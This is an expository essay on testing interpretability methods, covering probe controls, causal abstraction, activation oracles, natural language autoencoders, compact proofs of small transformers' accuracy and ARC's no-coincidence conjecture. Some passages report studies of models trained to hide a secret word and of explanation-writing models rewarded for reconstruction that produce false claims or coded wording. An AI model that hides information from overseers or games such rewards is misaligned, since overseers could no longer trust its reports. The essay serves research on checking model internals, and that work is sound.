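Researchers still use control tasks, and they choose what to randomize based on the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning lead to a correct answer when transplanted into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position.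 All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

### Any network, any algorithm

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Causal abstraction was meant to fix this by changing the activations and checking what the network does next. The researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate steps, then looks for an alignment map, an invertible function φ that rearranges a layer's activations so that each step has its own slot. To test the map, they

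1. run the network on two inputs and apply φ to the activations from each,
2. copy one slot from the second run into the first,
3. convert back with φ⁻¹ and let the network finish.

The test succeeds if the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests that succeed.

Most researchers use linear alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, provided five assumptions hold:

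- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No layer gives two inputs the same activations.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets φ identify the input and fill in the slots by running the algorithm. The third lets φ⁻¹ choose activations that make the network produce the algorithm's output. The map then does the computation, as the labels do in the waterfall example. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable, though some real networks may violate the second or third.

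The researchers also trained maps, because a proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of vectors and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal vectors or neither does. With non-linear maps, the network nearly perfectly matched an algorithm that checks each pair separately, in every layer. With linear maps, the match got much worse in the third layer, which on its own would seem to show where the network stores the comparisons. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

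The second task used Pythia, a family of language models. The model reads a sentence in which one person gives something to another, and has to name the recipient. The algorithm first works out the order of the names. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm almost perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect results at every stage, including before training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

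None of the maps could match the small network to an algorithm that starts by copying the first vector, probably because the maps were too small. The maps for Pythia failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. This suggests that these maps had partly memorised the training names, and that tests on unfamiliar inputs can expose some of the worst maps.

Linear maps may miss whatever a network encodes non-linearly, while unrestricted maps can find any structure in any network, and no principle determines how complex a map to allow. Linear maps followed Pythia's actual ability more closely as training went on. The paper treats this result as suggestive but could not turn it into an argument, partly because even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself.

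### Decoders that answer in words

Newer decoders are language models that describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences. They are far more powerful than a probe and have knowledge of their own. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests two such methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model with no special training for this, while LIT trains the model to answer questions about activations.

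Earlier work tested such decoders by having the target model read, for example, a country's name, then asking the decoder which currency the country uses. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to a model that saw only the text. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the text-only model both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from one layer's activations and had another model answer from the reconstruction. This method scored 82% on the currency questions, and LIT scored 78% reading the same layer. Success on these questions therefore shows that the activations preserve the input, which the data processing inequality allows even for a network that does nothing useful.

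To separate the two models' knowledge, they invented people with six attributes, including a home country and a favourite food, and trained the target model on their biographies. The table gives accuracy averaged over these attributes.

| What the target model learned | What the decoder knew | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes typical of people with such names | Could guess from the name | 33% | 23% |
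| The same attributes, shuffled among the people | Could guess, usually wrongly | 4% | 12% |
| Made-up names and attributes | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Made-up names and attributes | The same facts | 24% | 35% |
| Nothing | Made-up names and attributes | 27% | 37% |

In the last row, a faithful decoder should score zero because the target had never learned the facts, but both decoders scored slightly higher than when the target had learned them. Each attribute had at most ten possible values in the last two rows, so guessing accounts for part of the score, but a decoder can only guess among made-up values if it has learned them itself. The decoders were apparently identifying the name from the activations and answering from their own training.

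Activation oracles are a later version with broader training. According to Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, this training includes answering yes-or-no questions about a text and predicting the words before or after the point where an activation was taken. The prediction task needs no hand-written labels, but it also teaches the oracle to recover nearby text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to this "text inversion" and warns that an oracle can sometimes answer using its own ability as a language model. However, *Activation Oracles* reports that the oracles can recover facts and harmful tendencies that were trained into a model but appear nowhere in the input. This is better evidence than the currency questions, because an oracle could not answer just by reconstructing the input.

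Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to train the oracle not to use the shortcut. They split a model's written reasoning in two and asked the oracle about the second part, choosing questions that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but might be answerable from its activations. Together with other changes, this raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. On one task, explaining why a model is about to abandon a line of reasoning, even the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 when given the last 50 activations, higher than a model that read the full text. It scored 1.26 when given only the final activation. Bauer and colleagues still found that the oracles often made things up, and in many settings a person could learn as much by reading the reasoning.

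Training may also cause an oracle to miss information. In *When activation oracles learn not to read*, each target model had a secret word that it was trained not to reveal. Oracles made by further training one of these models rarely recovered that model's own word. So a decoder's failure to find information is also only weak evidence that the information is absent.

### Explanations judged by reconstruction

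*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method that seems to offer a way to check a description without knowing the right answer. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into text z. Another, the reconstructor, turns the text into an estimate ĥ(z) of the activation. The verbaliser is trained with the reward −‖h − ĥ(z)‖², which is higher the more closely the reconstructor recovers the activation from the text.

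But a good reconstruction doesn't require a true description. An activation is a function of the text the model has processed, so the reconstructor, itself a language model, may be able to recompute much of it from a summary of that text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding that much of the reconstruction quality comes from such summaries. Training can also produce wording that works as a code between the two models. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which audited 1,517 claims from one autoencoder, describes cases in which the reconstruction depended on a claim's wording even though the claim was false.

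*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests this by starting training from deliberately implausible descriptions. The resulting autoencoder explained 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The normal autoencoder's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that activation explanations can be both useful and unreliable. They tested whether a separate model could answer questions about the original text from the explanation alone. With explanations from the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, that model answered 79% to 86% of classification questions correctly, but over 75% of each autoencoder's claims contradicted the text or had no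 support in it. For a passage about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation gave three different real names, all wrong. An unsupported claim might still describe something the explained model represented internally, but that is unlikely to account for the wrong names. In the researchers' own training runs, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They propose rewarding explanations for narrowing down the whole range of possible activations, which slowed the growth in false claims but did not remove the incentive for useful falsehoods.

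A stricter test is whether a decoder helps someone who already has the text. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) has a predictor forecast how a model's behaviour would change if its input were edited, and lets the predictor consult oracles, autoencoders or similar tools up to five times. It excludes tools that alter the model's input or activations because a predictor could use them to approximate the experiment instead of predicting its result, which is the same problem as brute force. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) cites a result from the same year that, for predictions of this kind, activation-based tools added nothing beyond the model's written reasoning.

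### Limiting the decoder and comparing it with the input

The most common remedy is to limit the decoder's form, usually to linear functions. This makes sense if the network encodes the property linearly, but researchers have found that networks encode some properties nonlinearly. Linear decoders can also memorise, as the 71.2% accuracy on random tags shows.

Limiting the decoder's computation would follow the complexity theorists' rule more closely, because the limit can be compared with the computation the decoder is supposed to be reading. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion parameters and activations of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe that chooses among ten answers does about 41,000 multiplications, while the model does roughly 8 billion for each token it processes, about 200,000 times as many. Such a probe does too little computation to repeat the model's. If the decoder is another copy of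 Llama and writes a 20-token answer, it does about 160 billion multiplications, more than enough to answer many questions from scratch. But a limit on the computation a decoder does when it runs leaves out the computation used to train it. A probe's weights are a form of advice, and they can store answers that took a great deal of computation to find.

Comparing a decoder that has the activations with an equally powerful one that sees only the input avoids having to choose a limit on the decoder's power in advance. If the first can answer questions that the second cannot, the network has done some of the computation needed to answer them. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a suitable measure, usable conditional information, which is the information one variable adds for a given set of predictors that already have another.

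The result still depends on the decoder. Suppose a network receives the key and encrypted message from the earlier example and decrypts it. The same activations add a full bit of usable information for predictors that read one bit, but nothing for predictors that can compare two bits, because those can decrypt the message themselves. With unlimited decoders, the activations never add anything, by the data processing inequality, so finding that a decoder does no better with the activations than with the input alone cannot show that the network failed to compute the answer.

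Li and colleagues planted facts in the target model alone, which rules out the decoder's own training as the source of its correct answers. This method works because the experimenter knows which facts were planted. There may be no list of the facts a model learned in ordinary training, and a decoder trained on similar text may have learned many of the same facts.

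## Proving a small transformer's accuracy by brute force and by understanding

Someone who uses a decoder to interpret a network seldom has correct answers to check the interpretation against. For a network with few enough possible inputs, brute force gives the correct answer, so an interpretation is useful only if it gives nearly the same answer with less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested interpretations this way in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on a task with few enough inputs to run the networks on all of them. They then used mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it follows, to prove that the networks are accurate without running every input.

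In the task, Max-of-K, the network takes K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. The network has one layer and a single attention head, the component that sets how much each number in the input counts towards the output. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points. On average, the copies were correct on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

### The theorem and the length of its proof

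For each network, the theorem is a lower bound on accuracy:

share of all possible sequences that the network gets right ≥ b.

The proof combines a program that reads the network's weights and returns the number b with a mathematical argument, written by hand, that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. The full proof for a particular network consists of this argument and a record of every step the program takes on that network's weights. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications, that the program performs. They treat the computer's arithmetic as exact and leave rounding errors to later work.

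This length measures the computation needed to check a proof but excludes the work of finding it. Gross told Filan (2025), in *40*, an episode of an interview podcast, that the researchers do not count the time they spend studying the network. Some of the proofs break a matrix into simpler pieces, and the researchers count only the operations needed to confirm that those pieces are correct. An interpretation therefore serves as an advice string, and the work of finding it is not counted.

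### Running the network on every sequence

Each of the four places in a sequence can hold any of 64 numbers, so there are 64^4 = 16,777,216 sequences. Let v be the number of possible numbers, K the number of places, and d the length of the vector that represents each number inside the network, here 32. Brute force takes O(v^(K+1)·K·d) operations, because there are v^K sequences and the number of operations per run grows as v·K·d. For these networks the expression equals 2^37, but the estimated count is 2^47, or about 1.4 × 10^14, so the constant factor that the O notation omits is about a thousand. The calculation still takes only about a minute, and b equals the true accuracy.

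Each additional number in the input multiplies the count of possible sequences by 64, giving about a billion for K = 5, 10^18 for K = 10 and 10^36 for K = 20. At K = 20, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 10^21 times the computation used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

Brute force can also stop early. If the network is right on half of the sequences and the other half are untested, its accuracy is at least 50%. Someone who knows nothing about how the network works can therefore prove a bound in proportion to the computation they use, up to the true accuracy. A proof based on an interpretation of the network has to give a better bound for the same amount of computation.

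### The cubic proof

At the last position in the sequence, the attention head gives each number a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and passes on a weighted average of the numbers' vectors. Gross and colleagues found that the score depends almost entirely on how large the number is, so the order of the sequence hardly matters. Adding one to a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 77% of the weight when compared with 39 and practically all of it when compared with 20. The network then outputs the number with the most weight.

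According to Gross, the cubic proof requires only one insight, that the network finds the answer by attending to a single number, so everything else can count as error. The researchers then check only "pure" sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover 5, 40, 12, 20, they keep 40 as the largest number and 20 as the last, and fill the other places with copies of numbers already present, as in 5, 40, 5, 20 or 12, 40, 12, 20. If the network is right on all of these, it is right on the original. Roughly, this is because a weighted average is most extreme when all the weight is on the most extreme item, so a mixture of 5s and 12s can't cause more error than the worse of the two alone. The full argument is longer, because replacing one number also changes the weights on the others.

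The researchers also assume the worst possible order, which leaves at most v³·K cases, or about a million. Each case takes about K steps once the program has multiplied out the network's matrices and stored the results, so the total is O(v³·K²) steps. In practice this is about 2^25 operations, or 34 million, and the average bound on accuracy is 95.3%. The same number of operations would run the network on about four sequences.

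At K = 4, checking fewer cases accounts for only a small part of the saving, since the number of cases falls from 17 million to a million. Most of the saving comes from reusing the stored results, which is impossible if the program treats the network as a black box. At K = 20, checking fewer cases matters far more, because the number falls from 10^36 to about 5 million.

A bound of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 sequences on which the network might be wrong, although it is wrong on about 13,000. The proof is therefore little help to someone who wants to know whether the network ever fails in a particular way. Filan raised this worry, and Gross answered that the proofs already split the inputs into cases and bound the worst result in each. Researchers can therefore give dangerous cases more weight without a new method, Gross said, though the bound may be much worse.

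### Cheaper proofs and looser bounds

Gross looked for proofs that need less computation by first setting a limit, such as v³ or v² operations, and then asking how much of the variation in each part of the network he could cover within it. Checking every combination of the largest number, the last number and one other number takes at least v³ operations, so the sub-cubic proofs rely on two further facts. The attention scores hardly depend on the last number in the sequence, and the last number's direct effect on the output, which bypasses the attention head, is small. The researchers can therefore group together all the numbers well below the largest and assume the most damaging one. They can also find the worst direct effect once and add it to every case, instead of calculating it for each pair of largest and last number. If another number is too close to the largest, they count the network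 as wrong. This method takes O(v²·K² + v²·d) operations, or about 2^21, and proves an accuracy of at least 70.2%.

Half of that bound depends on an algebraic rearrangement. Suppose the researchers need the minimum of f + g, where f = y, g = −y plus an amount between −1 and 1 that averages zero, and y is either 0 or 10. The sum is never below −1, but if they minimise f and g separately to save time, they get 0 from the case y = 0 and −11 from the case y = 10, for a total of −11. If they first move the average of g for each y over to f, the separate minima are 0 and −1, which give the correct total. This works when a quantity varies a lot in one respect and little in another, and the researchers use the interpretation to find where that happens. Without the rearrangement, the sub-cubic proof takes the same amount of computation but proves only 34.9%.

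Other variants save work on the attention scores, which form a 64-by-64 table with one entry for each pair of last number and attended number. Calculating the full table takes on the order of v²·d operations. Because the scores depend almost entirely on size, a rank-one matrix (the product of one column and one row) reproduces nearly all of the table. This component is about 620 times as strong as the next. Using an approximation of this kind and bounding its error reduces this part of the work to the order of v·d² operations and gives an average accuracy bound of 67.5%. Another method takes only on the order of v·d operations, in proportion to the number of weights involved, but its bound is just 31.6%.

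| Proof | Growth in cost | Operations | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | v^(K+1)·K·d | 2^47 | 99.92% (exact) |
| Cubic | v³·K² | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | v²·K² + v²·d | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Low-rank attention scores | v²·K² + v·d² + v²·d | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Cheapest attention scores | v²·K² + v·d + v²·d | 2^21 | 31.6% |

The proofs in the last two rows require no less computation than the plain sub-cubic proof at this size. The term v²·d remains in both because the researchers found no efficient way to bound the part of the network that copies the attended number to the output.

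Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. They also trained 604 more networks with longer inputs or a larger range of numbers. The range is 64 throughout the next table.

| K | Brute force | Cubic proof | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic proof | Sub-cubic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2^47 | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| 5 | 2^54 | 2^26 | 94.1% | 2^22 | 70.5% |
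| 10 | 2^86 | 2^28 | 91.4% | 2^23 | 67.4% |
| 20 | 2^148 | 2^29 | 88.4% | 2^24 | 56.1% |

At K = 20, the cubic proof takes less than two minutes, but brute force is infeasible, so the researchers had to estimate the true accuracy from samples.

### Whether shorter proofs need more understanding

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by its unexplained dimensionality, the number of values it must look up because the interpretation does not supply them. Brute force treats the network as an unknown function that gives 64 output scores for each of 64^4 sequences, which leaves 64^5 = 2^30 values unexplained. The cubic proof leaves about 2^14, and the proofs that need less computation leave 2^12 or 2^13. Shorter proofs therefore tend to leave fewer values unexplained.

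This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program has to compute every value that the interpretation does not supply, and that alone partly links the two numbers. The link is also unreliable among the proofs that need less computation. The proof that uses the low-rank attention scores leaves about half as many values unexplained as the plain sub-cubic proof but takes about twice as many operations.

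A better test holds the length of the proof fixed. The rank-one approximation fits some of the 151 networks more closely than others, and where it fits better, the same proof gives a tighter bound. Closeness of fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound for one group of proofs, and for 22% to 42% in the networks with longer inputs or more numbers. So a more accurate interpretation tends to give a tighter bound, although much of the variation has other causes.

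Across all the strategies together, the relation reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. The researchers attribute this to compression, because a proof that uses more of the interpretation replaces more of the network with a simplified version, and each simplification loses something. They also concede that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

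### Small errors that add up

The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues approximated the whole product with only a small error. They also tried approximating each matrix separately, which would take less computation. Each error was again small, but they had to assume the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the accuracy bound worthless.

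A simplified case shows how this happens. Suppose the interpretation leaves out a random pattern of +ε and −ε from each matrix. With vectors of length 32, each entry in the product of the four patterns is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms of size ε⁴. Because the signs are random, most of the terms cancel, and the sum is typically about √32,768 ≈ 181 times ε⁴. But someone who knows only the size of the terms has to allow for a sum of 32,768 times ε⁴, about 181 times the typical size.

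In this network, the researchers can multiply the matrices out, and Gross thinks this would be feasible even in large networks. This method stops working when non-linear steps, such as ReLU neurons, come between the matrices. The researchers then have to consider every way those steps might behave, which amounts to running the network on every input.

Gross hopes that further training could remove noise that serves no purpose. But some of the noise is a side effect of parts that are useful elsewhere in the network, and training cannot simply remove those parts. He and his colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up. One way around this is to give up worst-case proof and estimate the typical effect of such errors, as ARC does.

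### The network as its own explanation

A network's weights predict every one of its outputs without error, but using them to find the network's accuracy requires running it on every input. The full network is therefore a completely faithful explanation of itself, but it saves no computation because it amounts to the brute-force proof. At the opposite extreme, a lower bound of 0% is true of any network and takes no computation to prove. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on what makes an interpretation good, describes compact proofs as a test of both an explanation's accuracy and its simplicity, and the full network passes only the accuracy part.

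Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, make the same criticism of an earlier study of networks that do arithmetic. The earlier researchers ran one layer on every possible input and described what the layer did. Yip and colleagues object that this description is equal to the layer itself and so compresses nothing.

Gross distinguishes between compressing the network and compressing the calculation of running it on every input. Only the second makes a proof shorter, so a smaller copy of the network would not be enough either. An explanation can even have more parameters than the network, as long as each input requires only a few of them.

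An explanation also cannot simply state the accuracy. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) requires the checking program to return a valid bound whatever explanation it receives, so the program cannot rely on unchecked claims. A false explanation can make the bound loose but never wrong. This is an advantage over rewarding explanations for good reconstruction, since those can score well even when they contain false statements. Gross sees this as a reason to grade AI-written interpretations the same way, because a system trained to produce short proofs of tight bounds would have no obvious way to cheat.

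A loose bound is poor evidence that an explanation is wrong. People have to turn the explanation into a proof, and as Wu and colleagues point out, they may make more pessimistic assumptions than necessary.

### Other tasks and larger models

Yip and colleagues applied the method to the non-linear steps that the Max-of-K networks lack. Their networks add two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours, and contain a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. They found that the layer approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. There are known ways to bound the error of such an approximation, so they could bound the layer's error in time proportional to the number of neurons, without running all 59² = 3,481 pairs of inputs. For the four frequencies they considered in their main network, they proved upper bounds of 0.48 to 0.70 on the relative error. Any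 bound below 1 is informative, but the actual error was only 0.03 to 0.05. The bounds also cover only this layer, not the accuracy of the whole network.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 such rearrangements, and so 14,400 possible inputs. They found a symmetry which implies that an idealised version of the network treats all these inputs alike, so a single run is enough to check it. The rest of the proof bounds the difference between the idealised network and the real one. With m neurons and G rearrangements, the computation required falls from O(m·G³) to O(m·G²). The average running time fell by about two-thirds, from 2.20 to 0.75 seconds, which is much less than the 120-fold reduction the formulas might suggest.

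The proof gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and about 0% for roughly half. The researchers found that many of the networks where it failed did not work the way the explanation describes. In the 55 networks without either of the defects they identified, the average bound was 91.7%. They also built a proof from an earlier explanation of the same kind of network, and its bound was 0% every time. That explanation was consistent with earlier experiments that altered the network's internals, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from those experiments on a network for which they knew it was false. This is probably the best evidence so far that a compact proof can detect gaps in understanding that other tests miss.

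In each of these cases, people wrote the proof by hand for a single task, which would not be practical for a language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate the proof from a crosscoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the activations of many layers from one list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The crosscoder serves as the explanation, and the proof has to bound how far the real network differs from it. These errors can grow from layer to layer. If each layer can triple an error, ten layers can multiply it by 59,049. Keeping the proof's computation small also requires treating features separately, so any interaction between features counts as a further error.

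The paper's main experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. With an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for an average of 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions raised this share to 80% but increased its reconstruction error by 20%. The errors are still too large for a useful bound on the whole model, and the bounds are informative only within a single layer of neurons. The method also does not fully handle attention or the steps that rescale activations between layers. Gross had predicted this result in 2025, telling Filan that the bounds would almost certainly be worthless unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as the dataset had examples, in which case the proof would save little computation compared with brute force.

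No compact proof yet gives a useful bound for a language model that people use. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports similar trade-offs between interactions and reconstruction error in larger models, including a story-writing model with 124 million parameters, but it only outlines how a proof for a whole model would work in principle. All the useful bounds on a whole network's accuracy are for networks with a single hidden or attention layer. Among these, the cubic proof for Max-of-20 covers the most possible inputs, about 10^36 sequences.

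## How much time a verifier of explanations may have

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for explanations that make a network's behaviour unsurprising. These are weaker than compact proofs, but the bounds from compact proofs are often too loose to be useful. ARC's plan would fail if networks often did surprising things for no reason. In 2023 its researchers formulated a conjecture that, in one simple setting, every case of a very surprising behaviour has a short explanation. Neyman published it in 2025 in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. Some earlier versions of the conjecture were nearly trivial, because the algorithm that checks the explanation had enough time to work without it.

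The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians believe some statements before anyone has proved them. For example, they believe that every digit appears equally often in π. If 3 made up 11% of the digits instead of 10%, that would be an outrageous coincidence. Gowers's no-coincidence principle holds that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The reason need not be a proof, as long as it would make the 11% seem natural.

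### The conjecture

The conjecture is about circuits, which are networks of simple gates that compute on bits. A gate is reversible if different inputs always give different outputs, and a circuit is reversible if all its gates are. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time verifier V that reads a circuit C and an advice string π, and that meets two conditions:

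1. For every C with property P, there is a π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The advice string π is the explanation. The first condition requires one for every circuit with the surprising property P, and the second stops V from accepting everything. π does not have to prove that the circuit has P, and V may accept some circuits that lack it. The time needed to find π does not count. Neyman expects that π could be not much longer than a description of the circuit, but concedes that V might accept advice that does not describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense.

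### Why property P is surprising

Suppose that C shuffled the 2^(3n) possible strings completely at random. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 2^(−n) of giving an output that ends in n zeros. Treating these chances as independent, the probability that it never happens is

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

At n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. On average, 1,024 of them would give an output that also ends in ten zeros, and the probability that none does is about 10^(−445).

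Many more circuits than this have P, because some have it by design. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has P because it turns the final zeros into ones. The estimate applies to circuits with no special structure, and it assumes that random reversible circuits behave like random shuffles, which nobody has proved. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues, who use reversible circuits to disguise programs, rely on a related assumption that builds on another conjecture by Gowers.

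P also has to be so unlikely that no circuit would have it by luck. Neyman suggests random circuits with n² layers of n gates, each acting on three bits. At n = 20 there are fewer than 2^240,000 such circuits, and each has P with probability about 2^(−1,500,000), so luck is not a plausible explanation for any circuit that has P. But at n = 10 there are more than 2^20,000 circuits and the probability is about 2^(−1,500), so by the same estimate a huge number of circuits would have P by luck. The crossover is at about n = 16. These small cases do not refute the conjecture, because it is asymptotic and V could store the answers for every circuit below a fixed size.

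### What a slower verifier could do

If V could take exponential time, the conjecture would be trivially true. V could ignore the advice, run C on all 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and accept if no output ends in n zeros. It would accept exactly the circuits with P, which are far fewer than 1% of random circuits if the estimate is even roughly right. At n = 50 this takes 2^100 runs, as many as checking a network with 100-bit inputs by brute force.

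V could also use much less time. In a random circuit, about one in 2^n of these inputs gives an output that ends in n zeros. V could therefore test a fixed list of 5·2^n inputs and accept if it finds no such output. It would accept every circuit with P, and a random circuit would pass with probability about e^(−5), or 0.7%, within the 1% that the conjecture allows. At n = 50 this is 5.6 × 10^15 runs, or about two months at a billion runs a second. So the conjecture would be true without any explanations even if V were limited to a small multiple of 2^n runs. A polynomial limit rules out both methods.

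The limit on a verifier's time has to be a growth rate. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, an essay by a former ARC intern, points out that checking every input takes "constant" time for circuits of one fixed size, just as perfect play does on an ordinary chessboard.

### A draft about triangles

ARC's researchers first tried the principle on random graphs, where a polynomial time limit is already too loose. Each graph has three groups of n points. Each of the 3n² possible connections between points in different groups is present with probability p, which is proportional to n^(−0.5). A triangle is a set of three points, one from each group, that are all connected to each other.

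The expected number of triangles is n³p³, which is proportional to n^1.5, and the standard deviation is proportional to n^0.75. A graph counts as surprising if it has at least about n^(1.75+ε) triangles, for some fixed ε > 0. This is about n^(1+ε) standard deviations above the average. If the number of triangles followed a bell curve, a random graph would be so unlikely to have this many that probably none of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs would be surprising by luck.

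With n = 10,000 and p = 0.01, a typical graph has about 3 million connections and a million triangles, with a standard deviation of about 2,000. Ignoring constant factors, a surprising graph has more than 10 million triangles.

A polynomial-time verifier can count the triangles without an explanation. In this example, it can go through the million connections between the first two groups and, for each one, check the hundred or so neighbours that one of its ends has in the third group. This takes about 10^8 steps, or about 30 times the number of connections in the graph. That ratio grows with the square root of n, so a linear-time verifier, whose steps are limited to a fixed multiple of the number of connections, cannot use this method on large graphs. The statement therefore limits V to linear time and the advice to linear length.

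With these limits, the principle can be proved as follows. Write the connections between two of the groups as an n-by-n table of ones and zeros, and subtract p from every entry. Give each point in the two groups a weight, so that the squares of the weights in each group add up to 1. The score is the sum of all the entries, each multiplied by the weights of its two points. In a random graph, no choice of weights gives a score much above n^0.25. If this bound holds for all three tables, the graph has at most about n·(n^0.25)³ = n^1.75 triangles. A graph with many more triangles must therefore have a table on which some weights give a higher score. Those weights are the advice, and V can compute their score in linear time.

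The researchers found this result relatively uninteresting because the setting was too simple. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended it to polygons with more sides and to permanents, which resemble determinants but are much harder to compute. ARC concluded that these settings were not rich enough either and moved on to circuits.

### Earlier drafts about circuits

The first circuit version used ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the surprising property was that the output is always 1. V can run such a circuit on a few inputs and accept if it gets 1 every time. If random circuits behaved like random functions, seven inputs would be enough, because a random function gives seven ones with probability 1/128, less than 1%. Seven runs take only a few times as long as reading the circuit, so reducing V's time from polynomial to linear would not have helped, and ARC had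 to choose a different property.

In the next version, the circuit had 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property was that it never outputs all zeros. A random function gives all zeros on about one input in 2^n, so V would usually need about 2^n runs to find such an input and could no longer use sampling as a shortcut. Both versions had another fault, which is that ordinary random circuits do not behave like random functions. Under some natural ways of choosing them, most deep circuits with one output bit give the same output whatever the input, so a circuit that always outputs 1 is not surprising. A reversible circuit cannot do this, because it gives a different output for each input.

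The choice of gates matters too. A Toffoli gate, a standard reversible gate, flips one bit if two others are both 1. A circuit made only of Toffoli gates maps an all-zero input to an all-zero output, so it can never have P. For such circuits, a verifier that rejects everything meets both conditions. Neyman's random circuits avoid this by choosing each gate from all 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. Neyman accepts that someone may still find a way of sampling that makes the current version trivial, in which case ARC would want to revise it.

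### From 99% to 100%

If V were required to make no mistakes, so that it accepted a circuit with some advice only if the circuit had P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This is the claim that every true statement of the form "no input does this" has a short proof that can be checked quickly.

The proof turns any ordinary circuit D, with n input bits and one output bit, into a reversible circuit on 3n bits. The new circuit reads its first n bits as x. If D(x) = 1, it leaves all 3n bits alone, and if D(x) = 0, it flips the last n. If D outputs 1 for some x, then an input that starts with x and ends in n zeros comes out unchanged, so the new circuit lacks P. If D never outputs 1, every input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n ones, so the new circuit has P. (Neyman's footnote gets this last step backwards, but the conclusion still holds.) A perfect verifier for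 P could therefore check short proofs that D never outputs 1. Every problem in coNP reduces to one of this kind, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, P is in coNP, so if NP = coNP, a perfect verifier exists.

Since most theorists doubt that NP = coNP, a reader asked ARC why a weaker version of it should be any more likely. ARC's researchers, who also think that NP and coNP differ, answered that 99% of random objects look random, but not all of them do. For example, the share of zeros in a long random string of bits is almost certainly between 49.9% and 50.1%, though a few strings fall outside this range. To meet the 99% condition, V only has to recognise that a circuit has some structure that could give it P. It could start by checking the proportions of different gates, and accept any circuit in which they are far from typical.

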